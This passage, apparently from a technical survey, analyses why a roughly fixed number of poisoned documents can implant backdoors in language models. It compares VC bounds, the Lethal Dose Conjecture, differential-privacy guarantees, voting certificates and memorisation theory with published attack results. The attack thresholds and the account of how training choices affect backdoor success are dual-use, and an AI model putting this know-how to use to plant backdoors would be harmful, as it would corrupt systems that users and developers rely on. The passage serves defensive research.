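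k/n = 250 / (2.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 10⁻⁶

and Vk/n is about 9,600. Multiplied by 42, the upper bound on the error rate is about 400,000, when no error rate can exceed 1. The bound would drop below 1 only with more than 10¹⁴ documents. The theorem of Chornomaz and colleagues requires a poison fraction below 1/(4V), which means at least 10¹³ documents.

If developers increase parameters and data in proportion, the V/n in Vk/n stays constant and the bound depends on k alone. The runs on GPT-3.5-turbo are evidence against explaining the pretraining results this way, since the threshold barely moved there even though only the dataset grew.

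The choice of learner is probably the most important of the three, because it produces a law based on the poison count even without rare inputs or very large models. The other two explain why the theorems would give little assurance even to a developer who adopted a better learner.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The VC dimension reflects the hardest problem that a set of models could face, so it gives the same tolerance for easy and hard inputs. Wang and colleagues propose a limit for each input separately. Suppose that the most data-efficient learner needs m clean examples to get a given input right. According to their Lethal Dose Conjecture, an attacker who knows the clean distribution, and can insert and remove examples, can then reduce any learner to guessing on that input by changing a number of examples of order

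n/m

In symbols, this is N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples the task needs. Intuitively, if one example in m is poisoned, a sample just large enough to learn from will typically contain poison.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few idealised problems. In one, instance memorisation, M equally common inputs have unrelated labels. A learner needs on the order of M examples before it is likely to have seen the target, and the attacker only has to relabel the copies of the target, about n/M in a training set of n examples. If the conjecture holds generally, voting over parts is as good as any defence up to a constant factor, provided the voting models learn from as few examples as possible. In image-recognition tests, Wang and colleagues used altered copies of the training images to make those models more data-efficient. At similar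 accuracy, the vote then tolerated about twice as many poisoned examples on one dataset and over three times as many on another.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that the estimate can be far too pessimistic when attackers only insert examples and only want to raise the overall error rate. This objection only partly applies to backdoor attackers, who usually insert examples but target particular inputs. They also point out that m is usually unknown, which is a more serious problem for backdoors because m could be almost anything for a triggered input.

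Perhaps the correct response to a triggered input is the response to the same input without the trigger, and clean text is enough to teach a model to ignore meaningless strings. Then m is fixed, and the tolerance grows in proportion to n. If m were 100,000, the limit would be on the order of 70 poisoned documents for the smallest model in the pretraining runs, which was trained on 7.1 million documents, and on the order of 1,550 for the largest.

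Alternatively, there may be no clean example that bears on the triggered input, as with an input that never comes up in the memorisation problem. If the trigger occurs in one document in 10¹⁴, m is about 10¹⁴ and n/m is far below 1. A single poisoned document could then defeat every defence.

Neither reading gives a threshold that stays between 100 and 250. But the conjecture limits only the best possible defence, and ordinary training can do worse. On the first reading, the number of poisoned examples that can be tolerated grows with the data, and the experiments would mean that ordinary training fails to achieve this.

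Which reading is right depends on what a learner may assume. In the memorisation problem, Wang and colleagues consider only learners that treat the possible labels of each input symmetrically, so these learners cannot assume that an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar one. A language model can reasonably treat a random string as irrelevant to the right response. But it should also learn from a few documents that a new command or file format does change the right response, and a planted trigger can look just like one.

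Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) formalize this ambiguity in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. They study learners that certify a prediction as correct, whereas the vote certificate guarantees only that it is unchanged. Roughly, they prove that a learner can certify a prediction only on inputs where all the available models with low error agree. A clean network and a backdoored copy of it have almost the same error on clean data but disagree on triggered inputs. If both are available, no learner can certify the correct response to those inputs from the data alone, though it may still be possible to certify that the response is unchanged.

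### Prediction stability on triggered inputs

Hanneke and colleagues' definition extends to backdoors if the test input carries the trigger. Write x + t for an ordinary input x with trigger t added. The extended requirement, which is not in their paper, is

Pr over S and x of [A(S′)(x + t) ≠ A(S)(x + t) for some S′] ≤ σ

For text generators, the comparison would be whether the output shows the attacker's behaviour. Attackers choose their own triggers, so a full guarantee would have to hold for every trigger t they might use.

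This version is stricter than a defence against backdoors needs to be, because it lets the attacker prepare a different training set for each input. A real backdoor uses one set of poisoned examples for all of them. To match that, the attacker must choose S′ before seeing x, and the quantity to keep small becomes

E over S of the maximum over S′ of Pr over x of [A(S′)(x + t) ≠ A(S)(x + t)]

The difference appears even without a trigger. On the two circles, an attacker who flips twenty labels can fool the plane-fitting learner at any input they choose, but each set of flips changes the learner's predictions only on a short arc.

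Existing experiments already give lower bounds on the second quantity. Each bound is the attack success rate minus the rate at which a clean model shows the behaviour on triggered inputs. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, the bound with 90 poisoned examples is about 80% at each of the three dataset sizes, if a clean model almost never switches. A failed attack proves much less, since a better recipe might have succeeded with the same number of examples. The extended definition gives the right quantity to measure, but it does not predict k*.

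### Certificates for language models

Vote certificates do not depend on how likely an input is, because a poisoned example affects only one model and so changes at most one vote, whether or not the prompt contains a trigger. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted these certificates to text generators in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, but they list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

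Generated text is difficult to certify for two reasons. The first is that each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for one token assumes that the earlier tokens have not changed. The whole reply is therefore only as secure as its least secure token. The second is that many changes are harmless. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply, with 10 for "You", 9 for "To" and 1 for something else. Changing one vote can replace "You" with "To", but the attacker must change seven, four from "You" and three from "To", to elect a harmful word that had no votes. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify stability, which means that no token changes, separately from validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output.

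In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the median prompt, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

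Certificates for free-form replies were much weaker. Tests on three models split a dataset of human preferences into 20 parts and used plain voting. The first token was certifiably stable against one altered example for 86% to 95% of prompts, but against nine for only 10% to 46%. The certified part of a reply averaged about six tokens with one altered example and at most half a token with nine.

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the 20-part ensembles with an existing backdoor method that poisoned 10% of the preference data. In the most vulnerable case, the attack success rate was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the ensemble. If the poisoned examples were spread evenly, each part had the same fraction of poisoned examples as the whole dataset but only a twentieth of the number. The drop is consistent with the number mattering, though voting or the smaller amount of training per model could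 also have caused it.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote. Extending the method to pretraining would mean training many much smaller models. A certificate against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and so at least 501 models. If developers divided the 260 billion tokens of the largest pretraining run among them, each would get about 520 million, enough for a model of 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

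A smaller ensemble would have no certificate against 250 poisoned documents but might still stop the attack. The certificate assumes that one poisoned document fully controls the model trained on it, but 100 failed to implant a backdoor at every model size that Souly and colleagues trained. If the data were split into five parts and the 250 documents were spread evenly, each part would contain only about 50, and each model could still have 2.6 billion parameters. An attacker who knew how the developers assigned documents to parts could concentrate the poisoned ones, but would need enough of them in three parts to win the vote. If the attack's success depended on the fraction of documents that were poisoned, splitting the data would not help in this way, because each part would have about the same fraction as the whole.

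## Differential privacy as a limit on groups of poisoned examples

Voting over parts of the data requires many models, while differential privacy gives a guarantee for one model trained on all the data, because it limits how much any single example can affect the outcome of training. Computer scientists developed it to protect personal records. If a model would probably have come out much the same without your record, nobody can learn much about you from the model. Likewise, an attacker cannot achieve much by contributing one record.

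### What the definition covers

A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities are over the algorithm's own random choices. A smaller ε means a stricter guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (This ε is a privacy parameter, unlike the ε that stood for a bound on influence in earlier sections.)

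O can be any set of models, including the set of all models that show the attacker's behaviour on a particular triggered input, so the guarantee holds for every input and every trigger. It also holds for every training set, even a partly poisoned one. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) distinguishes privacy from robustness to contamination on this basis. Robustness to contamination assumes that most of the data come from a well-behaved distribution and bounds the error in terms of the fraction an attacker has altered.

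When δ is 0, changing one example changes the probability of any behaviour by at most e^ε − 1, which is about ε when ε is small. For losses between 0 and 1, privacy with an ε of order 1/n therefore implies uniform stability of order 1/n. The converse is false. The mean is uniformly stable because changing one value moves it only slightly, for example from 0.4 to 0.401, but it is not private because that change raises the probability of the output 0.401 from 0 to 1.

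Adding random noise to the mean of n values makes it private. With noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/(nε), a shift of 1/n in the mean changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. For ε = 1 and a thousand values, the scale is 0.001, and an attacker who changes 250 values can shift the mean by 0.25, which is 250 times the scale. With a billion values, the attacker can shift the mean by only 0.00000025, but the noise shrinks in the same proportion, so the shift is still 250 times the scale. For a fixed ε, the guarantee therefore depends on the number of changed examples, not their fraction. It limits how detectable their effect is, not the size of that effect.

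### Private gradient descent

The usual way to train a neural network privately is a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, which Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, describe. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch and compute the gradient of each example separately.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that are longer than a limit C to length C.
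3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and take a step in the resulting direction.

Clipping ensures that one more example can move the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a move of that size hard to distinguish from chance. Both are needed because even a small move would be visible without noise, and one example's unclipped gradient could be much larger than the noise. Random batches also help, because most steps do not use a given example. An accounting procedure then combines the steps into values of ε and δ for the whole run.

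### From one example to 250

Let p₀ be the probability that a model trained on clean data shows the attacker's behaviour on a triggered input. After one changed example the probability is at most e^ε·p₀ + δ. After two it is at most e^ε(e^ε·p₀ + δ) + δ, and after k it is at most

e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

This property is called group privacy. It follows from replacing the examples one at a time, as for uniform stability, but here the effects multiply instead of adding up to kε, so the bound grows exponentially with k.

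Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied the idea to poisoning. Their attacker can alter, add or delete up to k examples and wants to minimise some cost that is never negative, such as the distance between the trained model and a model of the attacker's choice. Let J be the average cost over the randomness of training. When δ is 0, they prove that

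J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean)

Under ε-differential privacy, changing one training example can reduce the probability that the cost exceeds any given level by at most a factor of e^ε. The average cost is the integral of these probabilities over all levels, so it can fall by at most the same factor. Applying this bound once for each of k changes gives the theorem. An attacker therefore needs at least (ln τ)/ε poisoned examples to reduce the average cost by a factor of τ, however large the dataset is.

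With 250 poisoned examples and ε = 2, the factor e^(kε) is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. The guarantee is then only that the attacker's cost will be at least 10⁻²¹⁷ times its clean value, which is worthless. To limit the drop to a factor of e, ε would have to be at most 1/250, or 0.004.

That requirement is stricter than necessary if a clean model hardly ever shows the behaviour, because a very small probability can grow many times and still be small. The table assumes p₀ is one in a million and δ is 0.

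| ε | e^(250ε) | Highest possible success rate with 250 poisoned examples | Fewest poisoned examples that could reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10²¹⁷ | practically 100% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | practically 100% | 136 |
| 0.05 | 268,000 | 27% | 272 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.0012% | 1,360 |
| 0.004 | 2.7 | 0.0003% | 3,399 |

An ε of about 0.05 would thus rule out a reliable backdoor of this kind with 250 examples. That is still 40 times stricter than ε = 2.

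### The sum for a private language model

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At its release it was the largest open-weight language model trained this way. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, but one document can fill several sequences. The training mixture can also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

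The 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so they would fill about 410 sequences even without repetition, making the exponent kε about 820. For a behaviour with a clean probability of one in a million, the guarantee stops limiting the probability at seven sequences, about the length of four poisoned documents. From thirteen sequences on, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the guarantee does not limit the probability of any behaviour, however rare.

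Even this weak protection reduced accuracy considerably. VaultGemma answered 52% of an easy set of school science questions correctly, compared with 71% for Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. On a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11% and Gemma 3 scored 40%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google describes VaultGemma's overall performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the loss is probably in rare facts, which a model can learn only from the few examples that contain them.

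Some of the weakness arises because a single pair (ε, δ) only crudely summarizes the effect of k changes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates this effect directly, using the smallest valid δ for every ε. Its method also covers small changes to the test input, so it can certify that a weak trigger has no effect. The paper tests the method on two standard sets of small images, and certifying a prediction requires training many models.

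A rough calculation suggests that better accounting would not give VaultGemma a useful guarantee against an attack of this size. The model trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, so it used each sequence in its 13-trillion-token dataset about four times. Suppose that the poisoned gradients all have length C and point the same way, and that nothing later undoes their effect. The training procedure allows this case, so the guarantee has to cover it. Before scaling by the step size, 410 sequences then push the parameters by about 1,670C. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.614C per step, which accumulates to 0.614C × √100,000, or about 194C, less than an eighth of the push. A single sequence would push by only about 4C, which the noise would easily hide.

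The same calculation implies that adding clean data would help defend private training of this kind if developers keep the batch size, the noise per step and the number of passes fixed, whereas it hardly helped in the ordinary training runs of Souly and colleagues. The number of steps then grows in proportion to n and the accumulated noise grows as √n, so the number of poisoned examples needed to stand out from the noise also grows as √n. If developers instead keep ε fixed by reducing the noise as n grows, they lose this benefit.

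### Successful attacks as audits

Group privacy also works in reverse. If k poisoned examples raise the probability of some outcome from p₀ to p₁, and δ is negligible, then

ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k

Jagielski and colleagues used this to audit private training. They trained many models on a clean dataset and many on a poisoned copy, counted how often a chosen test classified the models from each dataset as poisoned, and allowed for sampling error. The number of runs limits what such an audit can prove. With 500 runs on each dataset and a test that never fails, an audit using one poisoned example can show only that ε is at least 4.54, at 99% confidence.

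An ordinary backdoor, with a patch in the corner of the image, worked poorly as a privacy audit. On a dataset of clothing images, the lower bound it gave on ε never exceeded 0.11, even when training used clipping but no noise and so had no finite ε. Jagielski and colleagues therefore designed an attack that still works under clipping. They placed the poisoned examples along the direction in which the training data vary least, where even a short gradient has a noticeable effect on the model. Its lower bounds on ε were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods, and within about a factor of ten of the proved upper bound.

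Later audits have closed most of that gap. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) extended the method to other private learners and found that a different poisoning attack worked about as well. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) came close to the proved ε of 8 on a standard image dataset, where a previous audit had found less than 1. It also showed that audits can expose faulty implementations whose real ε is higher than advertised. In *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024), an audit of the language model Gemma 2 used tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, much as an attacker would choose a rare trigger, and gave results similar to those for images. The guarantee for one example is therefore not just a product of pessimistic proofs, at least against an auditor who can observe training closely.

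The experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo can also illustrate the formula, though a formal audit would need many more training runs. Suppose the clean model answers a triggered prompt in German 0.1% of the time. Raising this to 80% with 90 poisoned examples requires an ε of at least ln(800)/90, or about 0.07, whether the dataset contains 1,000 examples or 100,000. If ε were 0.07 at 1,000 examples and fell as 1/n, 90 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 could raise the rate only from 0.1% to about 0.107%.

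So the attack rules out an ε that shrinks as 1/n from that starting point. But it does not rule out an ε of 0.1, which is far stricter than VaultGemma's, because a backdoor that takes dozens of examples is weak evidence about the influence of any one of them.

### Why private training does better than its guarantee

In practice, private training often stops attacks that its guarantee doesn't rule out. Ma and colleagues noticed that their attacks achieved less than the theorem allowed. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) give a larger example in *Amulet*. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 67,349 examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the string "cf" as the trigger.

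| Poisoned examples | Success without privacy | Success at ε = 8 | Success at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | almost 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy, because protection fades as the number of poisoned examples grows, but the results do not support this explanation. At ε = 1, the bound would allow five poisoned examples to raise the success rate from 1% to 98%, yet 67 had almost no effect. If the bound determined the threshold, the backdoor should also have needed only about an eighth as many poisoned examples at ε = 8 as at ε = 1, but the models behaved almost alike at both settings. Something in the training procedure must protect the model beyond what the guarantee requires,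 but this experiment did not test clipping and noise separately.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, did separate them. They tested both attacks on a model's overall accuracy and targeted attacks, which make it misclassify particular test cases without a trigger. They found that poisoned examples tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, especially when someone retrains a model that already fits the clean data, so clipping affects them more. With a single poisoned example, strict clipping reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on one simple classifier from 47% to 9%. When the attacker could use several, clipping left the success rate above 94% but raised the average number needed from about 1 to 5. Adding noise lowered the success rate to 7% and raised the average number needed to 27.5,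 but it also reduced the model's accuracy by about three quarters. Many of the useful settings had no meaningful privacy guarantee.

*Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, at mild settings, clipping and noise together protect text classifiers from backdoors better than either does alone. On film reviews, the attack on the language model BERT succeeded 50% of the time with clipping alone, 91% with noise alone and 34% with both. On two other datasets, the success rate stayed at 80% or more with either method alone and fell to between 31% and 45% with both. But on a smaller network, stricter clipping alone cut the success rate from 95% to under 1% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

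Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that privacy itself does not make models robust to poisoning. They trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits privately by adding a random term to its objective, which involves no clipping. The attacker inserted five mislabelled copies of a target image. In the median case, the loss on the target rose nine times as much in the private model at ε = 2 as in a non-private model, and 27 times as much at ε = 0.5. By contrast, at three of the four clipping limits tested, clipping without noise made the model more robust than ordinary training in about half of the cases.

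The experiment's measure of vulnerability includes any harm that privacy does to the target, even when the poison did not cause it. That is reasonable if the aim is to classify the target correctly, but it is weaker evidence of whether an attacker can install a chosen behaviour. The experiment does show that a valid privacy guarantee is compatible with poor resistance to poisoning.

The evidence therefore favours clipping as the main defence against a few poisoned examples with unusually large gradients, with noise becoming more important as their number grows. Both conclusions may fail against an attacker who adapts. Jagielski and colleagues designed their audit attack to get past clipping. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models reproduced planted text, but did not test backdoors. Clipping helped some of the models and not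 others, while adding noise at ε = 5 prevented every extraction from all four.

More privacy does not always strengthen certified defences either. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) studied models that many users train together. Stronger privacy always raised the guaranteed minimum on the attacker's loss. But it increased the number of poisoned contributions that a correct prediction could provably withstand only up to a point, probably because very private models were less accurate.

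Whether more clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed depends more on the difference between clipping and noise than on the value of ε. Clipping reduces how far each poisoned example can move the model, so it should raise the number needed by some factor that does not grow with n. Accumulated noise could make the number grow with n, as in the √n calculation. Waheed and colleagues kept their dataset size fixed, so they could not test either prediction. No one appears to have repeated the 250-document attack on a privately pretrained language model.

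## The view that learning rare patterns requires instability

Models trained with differential privacy make many of their extra mistakes on unusual examples. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that some of these mistakes are unavoidable. If many of the cases a model will be used on are rare, it can come close to the best possible accuracy only if single training examples can change its predictions. Feldman wanted to explain why image classifiers often fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, while getting only 50 to 80% of new cases right. The same argument suggests why ordinary training makes backdoors possible.

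### Why a good learner memorises

Image and text datasets contain many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, can be grouped by species, angle and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. A standard model is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i.

Suppose a training set of n examples contains a single member of some subpopulation. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, learning its label lowers the error rate by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, learning its label barely lowers the error rate. A learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so to avoid missing the useful subpopulations it has to memorise the useless ones too.

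Feldman makes this precise with a set of N items, each standing for one subpopulation and each with a fixed label. The learner doesn't know how frequent any particular item is, only the list of frequencies from which chance assigned them. Let m_ℓ be the expected number of items that occur exactly ℓ times in the training set and that the model still gets wrong. Then for any learner

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + Σ τ_ℓ · m_ℓ

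where the sum runs over ℓ from 1 to n, and

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

Here α is the random frequency of an item, and τ_ℓ is its expected frequency after it has been seen ℓ times. The labels carry no information about the frequencies, so every seen item that the model gets wrong adds its expected frequency to the error.

When 50,000 items follow Zipf's law and the learner sees n = 50,000 samples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. The learner's error rises by about this much for each example that appears only once and that it does not fit. The rarest item has a frequency of only 0.09/n. About 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not fit these samples has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error, which is about 15%.

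The argument depends on the data containing rare items with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proves that without such items, ignoring examples that appear only once adds almost no error. The argument still holds when some labels are wrong, as long as the observed label is still the most likely one. But if many similar examples reveal the correct label, memorising a wrong one increases error.

### Measuring memorisation

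Feldman's memorisation score for the i-th training example is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[A(S)(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[A(S∖i)(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

with probabilities over the randomness of training. It is the influence of an example on its own prediction. Pointwise hypothesis stability measures the same change in absolute value, if the loss is simply right or wrong, so the average score can't exceed its β. The average score also equals the gap between training and test error, apart from the effect of testing a model trained on one example fewer. A classifier that gets every training label right but only 75% of new ones therefore has an average score of about 25%. It lacks average stability as well as uniform stability.

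In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured these scores by training thousands of image classifiers on random 70% subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on a single training image.

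This supports the claim that memorisation helps with rare cases, at least for image classifiers that fit nearly all their training data. On a smaller dataset, Feldman and Zhang also froze the network's internal representation and retrained only the last layer. The number of training images with scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, so most of the memorisation must have happened in the representation.

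### A trigger as a rare subpopulation

Feldman mentions data poisoning only in passing, so extending the argument to backdoors is an inference. In training data, 250 documents in which gibberish follows a strange string look like a rare subpopulation, such as the logs of some obscure program. A learner that does well on rare subpopulations will tend to learn their patterns, including the attacker's.

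Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, reach a similar view from the defender's side. They argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. When they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats, adding a hat to other pictures made the classifier more likely to predict "cat". Triggers can also exist without poisoning, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor.

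The inference must also explain why the poison count need not grow with n. Under Zipf's law, τ_ℓ is about (ℓ − 1)/n for items seen more than once, so ignoring one pattern that occurs 250 times in 155 million documents would raise the error rate by only 0.00016 percentage points. But a learner that can't recognise the poison has to treat all equally rare patterns alike. Suppose it learns only patterns that make up at least 0.0035% of the data, the share that 250 documents made up when Souly and colleagues trained their 600-million-parameter model on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In the largest run, it would ignore anything that occurs fewer than about 5,400 times. If the data followed Zipf's law over 155 million items, the items expected to occur between 250 and 5,400 times would make up about 16% of the data. As the dataset grows, a learner that requires a fixed number of examples can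 learn these items, but one that requires a fixed fraction never will. Accuracy on rare patterns therefore favours the kind of learner that a fixed number of poisoned examples can backdoor.

### Why one example is not enough

In Feldman's basic model, one example is enough because the learner can store its label, but in pretraining, 100 poisoned documents were too few. Uncertainty about whether the pattern is real can't easily explain why so many are needed. If one ordinary document in a thousand turned into gibberish for no reason, the chance that three given documents would all do so is one in a billion. A handful of poisoned documents would therefore give an efficient learner reason to treat the pattern as probably real. Most of the poisoned documents are probably needed because gradient descent learns slowly, which would also explain why GPT-3.5-turbo needed fewer poisoned examples at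 a higher learning rate.

Language models learn facts slowly too. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) tests models with 360 million parameters on invented facts inserted into their pretraining text. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that, from early in training onwards, a fact's frequency in natural text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it.

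Models memorise a sequence after fewer exposures when the copies are exact. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) reports detectable memorisation in two models that forecast sequences of numbers, with 200 and 709 million parameters, after 8 to 10 exposures to a planted sequence. But the copies made up 19% of a small corpus and came at the end of training, and both conditions make memorising easier than it is in pretraining.

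These numbers are about the same size as the poison counts, as expected if models learn backdoors the way they learn other rare patterns. But the agreement is loose, because a range from 8 to 1,000 would fit almost any result. The numbers also depend on how success is defined. There may be no clear point at which a model has learned a fact, so *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall as a function of the number of encounters. Within a single corpus, a fact's count and its share of the text rise together, so you can't tell from correlations with frequency which of the two matters.

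Models learn facts slowly, which also counts against a simple application of Feldman's theorem. A model that needs hundreds of exposures to learn a fact misses most of what occurs only once, so it is far from the theorem's optimal learner. The long tail gives developers a reason to want models that learn from few examples, but it doesn't explain why the threshold for gibberish is between 100 and 250 poisoned examples. A better test would insert harmless invented facts and a backdoor into the same pretraining run, then vary the learning rate, model size and amount of clean data. If models learn facts and backdoors in the same way, the two thresholds should rise and fall together.

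### Does the behaviour carry over?

Memorising 250 poisoned documents does not by itself create a backdoor, because the attacker's behaviour must also appear on new inputs that contain the trigger. Feldman needs a similar assumption when each subpopulation contains many different inputs. This assumption, called coupling, limits how much the model's predictions on a training example can differ from its predictions on random members of the same subpopulation. For subpopulations seen ℓ times, the probabilities of any outcome may differ by at most 1 − λ_ℓ. Each failure to fit then adds λ_ℓτ_ℓ to the error instead of τ_ℓ. Nearest-neighbour rules can have perfect coupling if the subpopulations are far enough apart, and Feldman proves that some linear classifiers with many features come close. For deep networks, coupling seems plausible but needs testing.

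Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) provide a fairly direct test in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, kept the correct labels, and later added the pattern to test images. On three datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images, one to three altered images produced a clear effect when the pattern was strong random noise. The pattern raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 10 percentage points on many more test images than before. This is a weaker standard than attack success, since the predicted label need not change. But the association carried over to images the network had never seen, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Weight decay reduced the effect and gradient clipping did not, so clipping may be less dependable than the experiments on private training suggest.

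Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, derive an exact formula for carry-over in a simpler setting, a model that fits all its training data using a fixed set of features:

influence on another input = alignment × influence on the training example itself

Alignment measures how similar the two inputs' features are after removing everything that the other training examples can account for. The second factor is the regression counterpart of the memorisation score. For ordinary examples, its average square equals the test error, so a model that generalises well memorises few irrelevant details. Good generalisation does not prevent the model from memorising a poisoned example, because the attacker chooses a response that a clean model would not give. The model must change a lot to fit that response, however accurate it is on other inputs.

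The same setting suggests why one poisoned example may not be enough. Consider the part of a poisoned document's features that clean data cannot account for. Let the trigger contribute b to its squared length and the rest of the document a, and suppose that the documents have nothing in common except the trigger. Solving for the smallest change that fits k such documents shows that the share of the attacker's behaviour that reaches a new triggered input is

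k / (k + a/b)

If a/b is 50, this is 2% for one document, 67% for 100 and 83% for 250. The model can link the odd response in a single document to almost anything in the text, but the trigger is the only explanation that many documents share. The formula depends on n only through a. If more clean data accounts for more of each document, a shrinks, which would help the attacker. This extension of Bombari and Mondelli's result gives a law based on the poison count, but the curve is too gradual to explain the steep rise in success near the threshold.

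Backdoors also differ from the examples Feldman had in mind because their triggers repeat. A memorised ImageNet photograph usually helped a model classify one similar test image, whereas a trigger is identical every time it appears. *BackdoorBench* (2024) finds that image classifiers usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and attributes this to the uniformity of the poisoned examples.

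The memorisation score is also a poor detector of uniform poisoned examples, because removing one document changes very little when 249 others teach the same behaviour. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore measure the effect of adding one more example to k that already share a feature. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of a small image dataset with 1% of its images poisoned, and the effect was consistently positive. In another test with 5% poisoned, it was practically zero because the models already had more than enough poisoned examples.

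### Do larger models need fewer poisoned examples?

If a backdoor is another rare pattern, models that learn from fewer examples should also need fewer poisoned ones. Larger models memorise more. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) recovered 45.5% of a set of training samples from a model with 15 billion parameters and 38.9% from one with 3 billion. In the forecasting experiments, the Chronos model with 709 million parameters needed about 10 times as many exposures as pretraining provides for memorisation, while the one with 46 million needed 20 to 40 times the pretraining number.

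The pretraining attacks weakly support the same conclusion, since the larger models began to respond after somewhat fewer poisoned documents. Larger models' greater efficiency could therefore offset the dilution of poison by clean data, as Souly and colleagues suggest. But model size can't explain why the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning, where the model didn't change, so it is at most part of the explanation.

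### What stability would cost

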